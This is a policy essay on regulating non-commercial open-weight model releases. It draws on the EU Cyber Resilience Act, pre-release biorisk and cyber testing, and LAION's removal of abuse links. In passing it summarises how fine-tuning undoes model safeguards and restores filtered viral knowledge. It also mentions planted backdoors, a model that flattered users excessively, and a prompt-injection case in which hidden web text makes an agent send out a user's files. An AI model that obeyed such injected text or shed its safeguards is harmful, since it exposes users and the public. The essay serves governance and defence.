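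People who use open models don't report flaws the way users of open-source software do. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with about 1.4 million models on Hugging Face. Bug reports were the largest category of discussion about software, at 42.7%, followed by suggestions for improvement, at 28.2%. For models, the largest category was requests for help with using them, at 40%, followed by reports of how well they performed, at 22.3%. A software foundation can usually expect users to report problems with its code, but a model's publisher may have to seek out such reports, so a duty to run a proper reporting channel could achieve more for models than for software.

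### Old weights stay in circulation

After volunteers fix a software library, its users can install the new version and the flawed one gradually falls out of use, but a model's old weights keep working for anyone who saved them, even after the publisher corrects the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version because outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

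Tse and colleagues complain that a fix to open weights works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. That separates open models from closed ones, but the steward role is for open software, and a software steward can't make anyone install an update either. A fix to a free encryption library doesn't protect a router that nobody has updated for years. The difference between software and weights is therefore fairly small for accidental harm, and the CRA's approach of fixing the flaw and telling people about it suits models reasonably well.

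The comparison is weaker for misuse. The owner of a vulnerable router wants the fix because the flaw exposes her to attack, but someone who uses a model to write malware wants to keep the version that writes it best. Casper and colleagues conclude in their survey that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model, so the publisher can't rely on the model's training to stop him. Taking down the download page would make the model harder to find, but copies would survive on mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

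Old weights remain available permanently, so publishers should have stronger duties before release, at least for models that could do serious damage. This doesn't justify a duty to recall a model afterwards, because no publisher could comply with one.

### Nobody downstream answers for misuse

The CRA can regulate open-source stewards lightly because it holds manufacturers responsible for their finished products. *The CRA is not about open source* (2026) points out that the CRA is a product-safety law, from the same family as the rules for toys, radio equipment and machinery, and that open source appears in it mainly as an exemption or as a risk inside a manufacturer's product. For example, the steward of an encryption library can be lightly regulated because the company that builds the library into a router is responsible for the finished router.

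A company that builds Apertus into a product fits this pattern well. During the AI Act negotiations, McKinley (2023), then GitHub's chief legal officer, argued that whoever builds open components into AI applications should be responsible for compliance. That seems right for ordinary commercial use, since the company knows who its customers are and what they will do with the product, and the university usually knows neither. But a criminal who downloads the weights doesn't put a product on sale, so he has no duty of due diligence and no market surveillance authority will inspect his work.

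Criminal law can target people who misuse a model, as it targets a burglar rather than the shop that sold the crowbar, but only if the police can find them. This is difficult because a model running on a private machine sends its publisher no record of who used it or for what. Criminal law also acts mostly after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for preventing something as serious as a large attack on a hospital system.

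Firms between the publisher and the user could take on some of the manufacturer's role. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses making commercial distributors, including cloud providers, hosting platforms and fine-tuning services, liable for foreseeable harm when safeguards are missing or defective. That would cover people who rent computing power or use a hosted copy, but not a well-funded group with its own hardware. Tse and colleagues describe how such a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model, after which ordinary users can run the altered copy without special skill. The AI Act probably doesn't make that team a provider, because removing refusals takes so little computing.

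When a model is misused, its publisher is often the last organisation that a regulator can easily reach. This is the strongest argument for giving publishers more duties than stewards, but it doesn't justify making a university pay for whatever a criminal does with its model. That would be a heavier burden than a hardware shop bears for the tools it sells, and few universities would publish anything under it. A duty to look for serious dangers before publishing would be much lighter.

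### A model can do harm without a flaw

The CRA's reporting rules fit cases where the victim owns the product, because a flaw counts as actively exploited only when an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. Suppose a criminal runs an open model on his own computer to write malware. He owns the system, so he has the owner's permission, and the model has no flaw in the relevant sense, because it writes code as its developers intended. If the CRA's definition applied to weights, the university that released the model would have no exploited flaw to report, even if it knew about the attack.

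Models can also have the kinds of flaws found in conventional software. An attacker might plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Casper and colleagues think the long supply chains of open models make it easier for a single party to do this. The CRA's vocabulary fits this case well enough, because someone has tampered with a product and its users are the victims.

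A sceptic could point out that free software also does harm while working as designed. Security testers publish tools for breaking into computers, and criminals use them. Encryption protects drug dealers' messages as well as everyone else's. The CRA doesn't require the stewards of such programs to assess what criminals might do with them, so it seems unfair to require a university that publishes a language model to do so.

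The objection is a good one and should rule out any general duty to prevent misuse. But the author of a break-in tool knows what it does because she wrote it for that purpose. The people who train a model often learn what it can do only by testing it, and it may have abilities they never set out to teach. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge even from training data that has passed a safety filter. A publisher that hasn't tested its model may not know whether it is more like a spelling checker or a break-in tool.

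A steward of model weights would therefore have a different duty, to find out what a capable model can do and tell people. The steward would also have to report serious misuse after release, not only attacks on the model's users.

Some duties that seem to address this kind of harm would achieve little with open weights. For example, a law could require models to mark the images they generate so that people can recognise fakes, but Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who runs an open model locally can omit or remove the mark. Maris (2026), a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, also questions whether requiring marking of open models is feasible in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*. Maris is satisfied that the requirement applies only to models on the market. That limit may be good enough for marking, but it would be a bad general rule for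 safety, because a model that nobody sells can help with an attack just as well as a commercial one.

### The releaser trained the model

A steward usually looks after code that other people write. OpenSSF describes the role as distinct from both the software's creators and the companies that sell products containing it. A university that publishes a model, however, is normally its creator.

Ye and Zhou report that, among the people who changed models that organisations had published on Hugging Face, 79.6% belonged to the publishing organisation and 19.4% worked for Hugging Face, which leaves about 1% from outside. An earlier study of company-owned software found that outsiders had contributed 56.7% of the changes. The comparison is rough, since Ye and Zhou counted people and the earlier study counted changes. But even if Hugging Face's staff count as outsiders, the figure for models rises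 only to about 20%.

Ye and Zhou also interviewed ten developers with experience of both kinds of project, who thought the gap was likely to last. A team can't split a model's layers among groups of volunteers, because the layers have to be trained together. A change to the weights shows up as different numbers in a huge file, and no reviewer can tell from those numbers what the change does. Cost also keeps people out. One interviewee's company had invested more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing.

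Article 24 only requires a steward to "foster" secure development, which makes sense for a foundation that can't give orders to volunteers. This lack of control is one of the main reasons for keeping stewards' duties light, and it doesn't apply to the Swiss universities that trained Apertus. They chose the data, ran the training and could test the model before anyone else had it, so it is fair to expect them to take safety measures themselves rather than just encourage them.

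On the other hand, a steward under the CRA can also be the software's developer. Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements* explains that the role includes certain entities, including nonprofits, that develop and publish free software. So having made the model itself wouldn't disqualify a university.

The CRA already bases a steward's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities on its part in developing the software. By the same rule, a university that trained the whole model would have each duty in its fullest form. Its duties would be stronger than a typical foundation's, but they would require no new principle.

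A developer that retrains another organization's model can account for only part of the result. The Shanghai AI Laboratory made Atria Dawn by retraining Z.ai's finished weights, so it can't be expected to explain what went into Z.ai's training data. It can explain its own changes and test the resulting model. A fair rule would require it to do both and let it rely on Z.ai's documentation for the rest, if Z.ai has published any.

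### One decision to publish

A busy open-source project may accept changes every day, which would make it hard to say when the software became available. Models change much less after publication. Ye and Zhou found a median of 24 recorded changes per software project and two per model. One of their interviewees called GitHub a workshop and said platforms like Hugging Face were more like registries for distributing finished models.

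A law can require a check when a university decides to post a model's weights, without interfering in the team's daily work. The same check would be a nuisance for a software project that publishes a small update every week. It would also matter less there, because the project can correct a bad update with another one.

Publishing a model can involve more than one decision. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in steps. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access, and it posted the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The model later produced working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, so a careful release doesn't remove the danger, though it can give defenders some time. Publishers also release new versions, and each may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk grows substantially.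 Tse and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the data, training methods, architecture or tools change materially.

These complications affect how often and how thoroughly a publisher should run the check, but they don't undermine the idea of having one. A university that corrects a few formatting errors in Apertus shouldn't have to repeat every test, but one that retrains the model on a large collection of computer code probably should repeat the cybersecurity tests. The CRA places no equivalent duty on stewards, so lawmakers would have to write a new one.

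### What to copy and what to replace

The table applies these arguments to the parts of the CRA's role. Its judgements go beyond what is explicit in inno3 or the other proposals.

| Part of the CRA's steward role | For non-commercial model releases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only organisations can be stewards | Copy | Training a large model from scratch nearly always takes an institution |
| Written policy, fitted to the organisation | Copy, with binding steps for the releaser's own staff | The releaser controls the training and doesn't depend on volunteers |
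| Cooperation with authorities on request | Copy | The releaser knows most about how it made the model |
| Sharing knowledge of flaws | Copy, with an active search for reports | Users of models seldom send bug reports unprompted |
| Reports of severe incidents on the steward's own systems | Copy | An attacker who swaps the weights on a download server does much the same as one who alters a software package |
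| Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities | Keep for tampering and similar attacks; replace for misuse | A criminal who runs the model himself needs nobody's permission |
| Reliance on a manufacturer downstream | Keep for commercial products; replace for misuse | Nobody sells a product that a regulator could inspect |
| No check before publication | Replace for capable models | The releaser can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded |

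The parts of Article 24 that can be copied for AI models are mostly about organisation and communication. The article has no counterpart to the most important protection against misuse, which is finding out what a model can do before releasing it. If lawmakers only added the words "or AI model" to the article, a university could comply fully and still discover some of its model's capabilities only after release.

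The Centre for Future Generations' warning is therefore right about the text of the steward role, but it is less persuasive against the CRA's method, which is to require of each organisation only what it can do. A foundation can't order volunteers to write secure code, so the CRA doesn't require it to. A university can't recall its weights or monitor everyone who runs them, but it can test a model before publishing it, and a tier built on the same method would require such testing.

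The answer also depends on the model. For Pythia, or for Ai2's small Olmicro models, the parts marked "copy" would probably be enough, and a demanding check before release would waste researchers' time. The parts that need replacing matter for a model like Atria Dawn, whose publisher started from a company's near-frontier weights and may have no duties under the AI Act.

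## What could a releaser be asked to do and disclose before release?

Non-commercial publishers already disclose a lot about how they build their models. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues compare ten large language and biology models in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Only three have public weights, data and training code, and nonprofits built or led all three: the Arc Institute's Evo 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo 2. DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 come with weights only.

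Non-commercial publishers say much less about how their models could be misused, so a new duty would make the most difference there.

### What releasers test now

Evo 2 is one of the better examples of safety work before release. Its developers consulted outside experts, left a class of viruses out of the training data, checked how the model performed on those viruses, and tried to make it generate proteins from human viruses. Brixi and colleagues add that few such assessments of biology models exist.

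Some academic teams do much less. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, briefly assesses the biosecurity risk and concludes that it is low. It reports that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans, and that four of those are on a US list of bioterrorism agents. These figures describe the training data and don't measure what the model can do.

For language models, legal compliance has had more attention. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first Swiss model, has "open and compliant" in its title and lists two advisers from the law firm Vischer. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that community projects such as EleutherAI's GPT models typically lacked formal release governance and systematic threat modelling. Large companies were not reliably better, as Meta had released Llama 4 without any public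 assessment against its own safety framework.

Several leading developers have said they filter hazardous material out of their training data. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they checked the result. A university could disclose all of this in a few pages.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

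Evo 2 learns biologically important patterns in DNA by predicting the next letter of a sequence. A model that had learned these patterns for human viruses might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Brixi and colleagues therefore trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

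The exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses' genomes badly, its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects, and attempts to generate such proteins with it gave effectively random results. Arc Institute said in its public announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), that the scientists had ensured the model would not answer productively about these pathogens, but Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the safeguard.

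Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned it on some viruses and measured how well it predicted others. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, the model predicted a species whose close relatives were in the new training data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. More distant relatives were harder to predict. In one virus family, 1,000 training steps improved predictions by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

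They also tested how well the model could rank mutations by their effect, scored from 0 (no relation to laboratory measurements) to 1 (perfect agreement). About 29 hours on an H100 raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

Wei and colleagues then got almost the same score, 0.159, without fine-tuning the model. They used a few thousand measured mutations to fit a simple formula to the model's internal activity. The method also worked to some extent on Llama, an ordinary language model, but Evo 2 did 53% better. Some relevant knowledge was apparently in Evo 2 from the start, and checks of the model's outputs alone had not revealed it.

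These scores are still low, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities are limited and not readily exploitable. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 harmful viruses and had it predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so someone who wanted these predictions would have little reason to tamper with Evo 2.

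Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 that includes the missing viruses, so neither team could measure exactly what the exclusion had achieved. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average mutation score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely affected other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. But most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the only one for which the team could be confident that mutation scores had fallen.

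Restoring the lost performance took at most 20 hours on an H100, or less than $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for a much larger one.

Excluding the viruses was still sensible because it made Evo 2 less useful to a careless or unskilled person and did little harm to the rest of the model, although Black and colleagues point out that such limits may also hold back work on vaccines. The exclusion doesn't stop a competent attacker who is willing to spend $80, so a publisher that relies on it should disclose this.

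### Filtering hazardous text in Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried the same idea on language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed text that could be relevant to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter began with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. The team ran the rest through a small classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged.

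Running the classifier took less than 1% as many operations as training the model. The whole filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, it cost roughly $11,500. A nonprofit that can afford to train a model can probably afford that too.

The filtered models lost no measurable general ability. On a version of the biological-threat test that didn't show the possible answers side by side, they did no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous text, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so users are unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

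But a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a passage containing the answer, it did about as well as an unfiltered model. Anyone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may not add much in such cases. None of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work better for precise scientific knowledge than for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

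The two teams differ on how much protection 10,000 steps provides. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text is the main difficulty, since the hazardous documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Both could be right about language models. For biology models, O'Brien and colleagues' argument is weaker, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

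Filtering training data is also possible only for whoever trains the original model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which retrained Z.ai's model, could not remove anything from Z.ai's training data. A legal duty to filter would therefore miss the non-commercial releases closest to the frontier, while a duty to test a model and explain any filtering would cover them.

### From a security policy to a release policy

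A university's counterpart to the steward's cybersecurity policy could be a release-safety policy, perhaps a few pages long.

The policy should name the person or committee that decides on release. The head of the training team should not decide alone, because by the time a model is finished, they may have worked on it for years and promised it to funders and users. Many universities already have committees that review risky biological experiments, and a release committee could recruit members with the right experience from them.

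The hazards a releaser tests for should depend on the model. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons that differed greatly in urgency. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while the research organisation RAND looked mainly at general language models. For a language model, the obvious hazards are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. A DNA model can't write malware, so its publisher should concentrate on pathogens.

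The policy also has to specify how much effort testers will make. Evo 2's developers tested the version they planned to release, but an attacker can modify the model. A publisher should therefore also test a capable model after fine-tuning, and should give a language model relevant documents during testing. A serious attack can cost less than $100 in computing, so a publisher can try one for a similar amount.

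Black and colleagues want evaluations that can show, with enough confidence, that harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Average scores are a poor guide to this, because someone with bad intentions can discard a hundred useless designs and keep the one that works. But Black and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out how to run such tests. A law that required proof of safety today would in effect ban some releases, so for now it would be fairer to require releasers to make a serious attempt to find the danger and report the results honestly.

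The publisher should decide before testing which results would stop a release, because a bad score is easy to explain away afterwards. One workable rule would be to compare the model with those anyone can already download. If the new model is clearly better at a hazardous task, even after fine-tuning, the committee would have to restrict the release or hold it back. The publisher could still argue that a release adds little marginal risk, but would need evidence for it.

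The comparison can't be the only rule, though, because small increases in risk add up from one release to the next. The policy should also set a fixed limit, which a model would cross if, for example, an outside expert judged that it would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

Finally, the publisher should keep a record of the version it tested, the tests and their results, the reasons for its release decision, and any planned tests it skipped. Without this record, an authority could verify little about the release.

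### Choosing how widely to release

A bad test result doesn't have to end in a choice between full release and none. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. AI safety institutes, together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, develop test methods and risk thresholds.
2. The developer tests its model against specific threats and makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given form of release is safe.
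3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can publish the weights for everyone. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
4. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer can give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it has checked. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already share data in this way.
5. The developer can also offer a sandbox, a controlled environment in which people use the model without getting the weights.
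6. If no form of access is safe enough, the developer doesn't release the model. Better safeguards might later allow wider access.

The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so a university couldn't apply it without first deciding for itself how much risk is too much.

The restricted options also have practical problems. If a single vetted researcher leaks the weights, they become permanently available to everyone. A sandbox avoids this, but someone has to pay for the computers and watch for abuse. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements need continuing investment. The Swiss universities have a national computing centre that could perhaps run a sandbox, but a small nonprofit would probably need a partner.

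As a rival approach, *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for governing the embargo period before a biological model becomes widely available. Evaluators would use this period to estimate both what the model can already do and what it might learn from additional biological data.

An embargo would suit universities, which are used to waiting for peer review before a journal publishes their work, but they often release their models long before then. Evo 2's developers released it with a preprint in February 2025, more than a year before *Nature* published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). If the journal's reviewers had found a serious danger, it would have been too late to recall the weights.

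For most university models, a delay of a few weeks between finishing the tests and posting the weights would probably be enough. The team could use that time to show the results to outside experts, and would not need a sandbox or a system for vetting users. A model that did badly on the tests would need one of the more restrictive options.

### What to tell the public and what to tell an authority

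A model's users and the researchers who study it need to know which hazards the publisher tested for, how hard it tried, roughly what it found, and what it didn't test. They also need to know how easily someone could undo the safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their finding could be dangerous, but published it because it shows that other protections are needed.

They did withhold their models' weights, their filtered and removed data, and their fine-tuning code. Other teams have made different choices. Black and colleagues left some details out of their methods section and offer their code only on reasonable request. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but not the text the filter removed. Wei and colleagues published their test framework, on the grounds that the datasets and code they used were already public.

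A sensible rule would be to publish conclusions and hold back recipes. The following should normally go only to an authority or a vetted expert:

- prompts that reliably produced dangerous answers
- the data and settings that restored a hazardous ability
- working attack code, or biological sequences that the model produced in hazard tests
- lists of the documents or sequences that a filter removed, which could serve as a reading list for an attacker

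This is harder for publishers that release all their training data, because comparing it with the original public sources may show what is missing. They may have to choose between describing the filter in full and publishing all of the data.

Secrecy can also protect a publisher from embarrassment, so a university should have to disclose that it ran a test and whether the model passed. If it withholds a method, it should say so and give the method to the authority, which can check that the public summary is fair. The authority would need staff who understand the material and secure storage, since a collection of sensitive methods from many publishers would be an attractive target. It would be safer to let publishers keep the most sensitive files and show them to the authority on request.

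The AI Act's documentation duties only partly overlap with what a releaser could be asked to disclose before release, because the provider of an open general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to give the authorities the model's test results.

### A minimum file for two models

Suppose a university wants to publish a general language model with 32 billion parameters, and a nonprofit institute wants to publish a DNA model with 7 billion. The file described here is an illustration that no law or published scheme sets out, and its costs are rough estimates.

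The language model is trained on 6 trillion tokens and the DNA model on 2.4 trillion, the same number as the smaller Evo 2. An H100 costs $4 an hour and performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which is consistent with the figures Maiwald and colleagues use. A staff member costs $150,000 a year for 220 working days, or about $680 a day. Suitable public tests exist for both models, and the staff know how to run them.

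Training the language model takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 960,000 hours on an H100, or $3.8 million. A fine-tuning test as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance* takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

Each run takes about 49 hours, so four runs for biology and four for cyberattacks take about 390 hours. Generating a billion tokens of test answers takes perhaps another 370 hours, if chips are about seven times less efficient at this than at training. Doubling the total to allow for mistakes and repeats gives roughly 1,500 hours, or $6,000.

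For the DNA model, 15 fine-tuning runs take 435 hours at 29 hours each, the run length that Wei and colleagues used. Adding some time for scoring and doubling the result, as before, brings the total to about 1,000 hours, or $4,000.

| Part of the file | Language model, staff days | DNA model, staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Release policy, with a named decision-maker | 5 | 5 |
| List of hazards, and results that would stop release | 5 | 8 |
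| Tests of the model as it will be released | 20 | 10 |
| Tests after fine-tuning | 15 | 15 |
| Review by an outside expert | 5 | 10 |
| Public summary and restricted annex | 10 | 8 |
| Meeting and written decision | 3 | 3 |
| **Total staff time** | **63 days** | **59 days** |
| **Computing** | **1,500 H100-hours** | **1,000 H100-hours** |
| **Total cost** | **About $49,000** | **About $44,000** |

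Two people could finish either file in about six weeks. The staff-day estimates are the least certain figures. A team that has never tested a model's hacking skills might need twice as long. For a second release, a team could reuse most of the first file.

In the language model's public summary, the team might report that it tested for cyberattacks and biological threats, that fine-tuning improved the model's results, and that the fine-tuned model still did no better than models already available. The annex would contain the fine-tuning data and the prompts. In the DNA model's summary, the institute would state which viruses it excluded and how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. It might also warn, as Evo 2's developers did, that further training can weaken this safeguard.

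The file leaves out filtering, which would cost the university more than all the tests. If the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* filter scales with the amount of text, filtering 6 trillion tokens would take about 31,000 hours and cost around $126,000, or 3% of the training budget. The university should probably filter the data, but a minimum duty could require it only to explain its choice.

The file adds a little over 1% to the cost of training the language model, which is hard to call excessive. Training the DNA model costs only about $340,000, so its file adds 13%. That is a substantial burden on a small institute, although a DNA model, unlike the language model, may have no comparable model that people can already download.

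The file would make no sense for very small models. The smallest of Ai2's Olmicro models has 275 million parameters, and training it on even 6 trillion tokens would cost about $33,000, less than preparing the file. A page on the training data and the model's likely abilities, like the one in *Protein Set Transformer*, would be enough.

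## What could a releaser be asked to do when something goes wrong after release?

Tests before release will miss some problems, and others only begin once other people have the weights. A publisher can't take the weights back, but it can still find out what happened, warn people and limit the damage. A law that required this would have to specify which events it covers, because people often use language models for foolish or unpleasant things and no authority wants a report on each one.

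### Which events are worth reporting

The five events in the table are a proposal, since existing law has no such list for models like Apertus. The last column compares them with the two events a steward may have to report under the CRA: an actively exploited vulnerability and a severe incident.

| Event | Example | Do the CRA's terms fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered files | Someone replaces the official weights with a version that has a back door | Yes, as a severe incident, if the publisher provides the server |
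| Unsafe flaw | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent built on the model send out its user's files | Yes, once an attacker has used the flaw; usually no if there is no attacker |
| Unlawful or personal data in the training set | The training data include private medical records | No |
| Dangerous ability found late | Researchers find that a day of fine-tuning makes the model good at breaking into computers | No |
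| Serious misuse | A gang uses the model to attack a hospital | No, because the gang runs the model on its own computers |

The CRA's terms fit tampering better than they fit other problems after release, but Article 24(3) covers only systems that the steward itself provides, and universities usually post their weights on Hugging Face. If an attacker stole a university's Hugging Face password and swapped the weights file, the university could argue that it had no duty to report it. A rule for AI should cover the official copy of the weights, whoever owns the server.

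The CRA is also little help when a model hurts people without an attacker. Suppose a medical model regularly recommends the wrong dose of a drug for children. It leaks no data and runs no malicious code, so this is hardly a cybersecurity incident, but every clinic that uses the model needs to know. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), would work better because it includes death and serious harm to health, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

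The CRA exempts vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing from mandatory reporting, which is nearly the opposite of what is needed when researchers find a dangerous ability in a model after its release. The exemption makes sense for software, where a fix is usually on the way and early publicity helps attackers. With open weights, everyone who might misuse the ability already has the file, and the researchers' discovery may be the only warning before someone does. The publisher could be required to report any finding that would have stopped the release under its own release policy.

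A duty to report misuse has to depend on what the publisher knows. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts that developers will struggle to monitor misuse after release. The Code encourages them to document their models clearly and explain the risks to people who build on them. The CRA likewise doesn't require manufacturers to search their old products for problems. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that manufacturers don't control how they learn of a problem, and that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. A university should have to read reports of misuse that people email to it, but it shouldn't have to search criminal forums for traces of its model.

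### How LAION handled illegal material in its dataset

The best-documented response by a nonprofit concerned a dataset, not a model. LAION, a German research organisation, published LAION-5B, an index of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. The index held no images, so developers downloaded them through the links to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

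In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that the dataset led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Tech Policy Press that the study began in about September 2023. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, he had continued to pursue the subject after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed a suspicious link.

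The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find other possible abuse images. They did not look at the abuse images themselves. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers reported the image links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

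LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M on 19 December 2023. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said in a statement that day that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of such material. It also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

The cleaning took eight months. LAION (2024) describes it step by step:

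- In February and March 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied fingerprints of 2.2 million images, plus a list of links. They matched 18 entries in the dataset.
- In March, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million fingerprints, which matched 1,129 entries.
- In April, Thiel supplied 3,114, which matched 1,714.
- In May, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of these but removed every match.

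The matches with suspected abuse images add up to 2,861, but LAION puts the total at 2,236, presumably because the lists overlap. LAION found the matches without opening any links, by comparing the lists with fingerprints it had computed for the whole dataset in March 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into it. Other publishers of training data could also compute fingerprints in advance, since doing so after a scandal would be much harder, when many links no longer work and opening the others may be illegal.

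On 30 August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and said this refuted claims of many thousands. The total number of links to abuse images could be higher, because the partners' lists contain only images that someone has already found, and the type of fingerprint LAION used matches only exact copies of a file, so it would miss a resized copy. On the other hand, LAION thinks that about 1,228 of the matched links were already dead. It also removed around 65 million entries that its filters flagged as suspicious, which probably included many that the lists had missed.

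LAION's response was quick and unusually open, but it came late. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021, in public chats. LAION had filtered the original dataset, and now concedes that filters alone aren't reliable enough. It recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web first obtain the lists from the child-protection organisations.

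### The copies and the models

Withdrawing the dataset did not remove the copies that people already had. LAION couldn't publish a list of the 2,236 links for them to delete, because that would have been a directory of abuse images. Instead, people could compare their copy with the metadata of Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so an abuser can't use the comparison to pick out the illegal ones. But LAION couldn't make anyone do this. The Stanford researchers had warned that open datasets are hard to clean when no central body hosts the data.

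The models were a bigger problem, because cleaning a dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. When Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of these was an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford study identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway, the company that removed it from Hugging Face, did so on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the study and days after an outside researcher asked why it was still there. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained code.

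Someone else has since put the model back online. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes itself as a mirror of Runway's withdrawn page. In a November 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn wrote that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark-web communities it describes. Some offenders fine-tune them on real abuse images.

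It is hard to say how much the illegal training images contributed to this. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says they don't necessarily influence the model's output drastically, since a model can combine what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. A version of Stable Diffusion trained without those images might have been nearly as dangerous if it had still learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. A duty to report illegal training data is worth having, but it would not have addressed much of what made this model harmful.

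### The filter that Apertus promised

The Swiss universities planned for the milder problem of someone asking them to delete personal data that the model has already learned. When they released the first Apertus in September 2025, its use policy promised that users could regularly download a file of hash values. A hash is a string of characters computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can read the text directly from the hash. *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a discussion thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the policy's promise.

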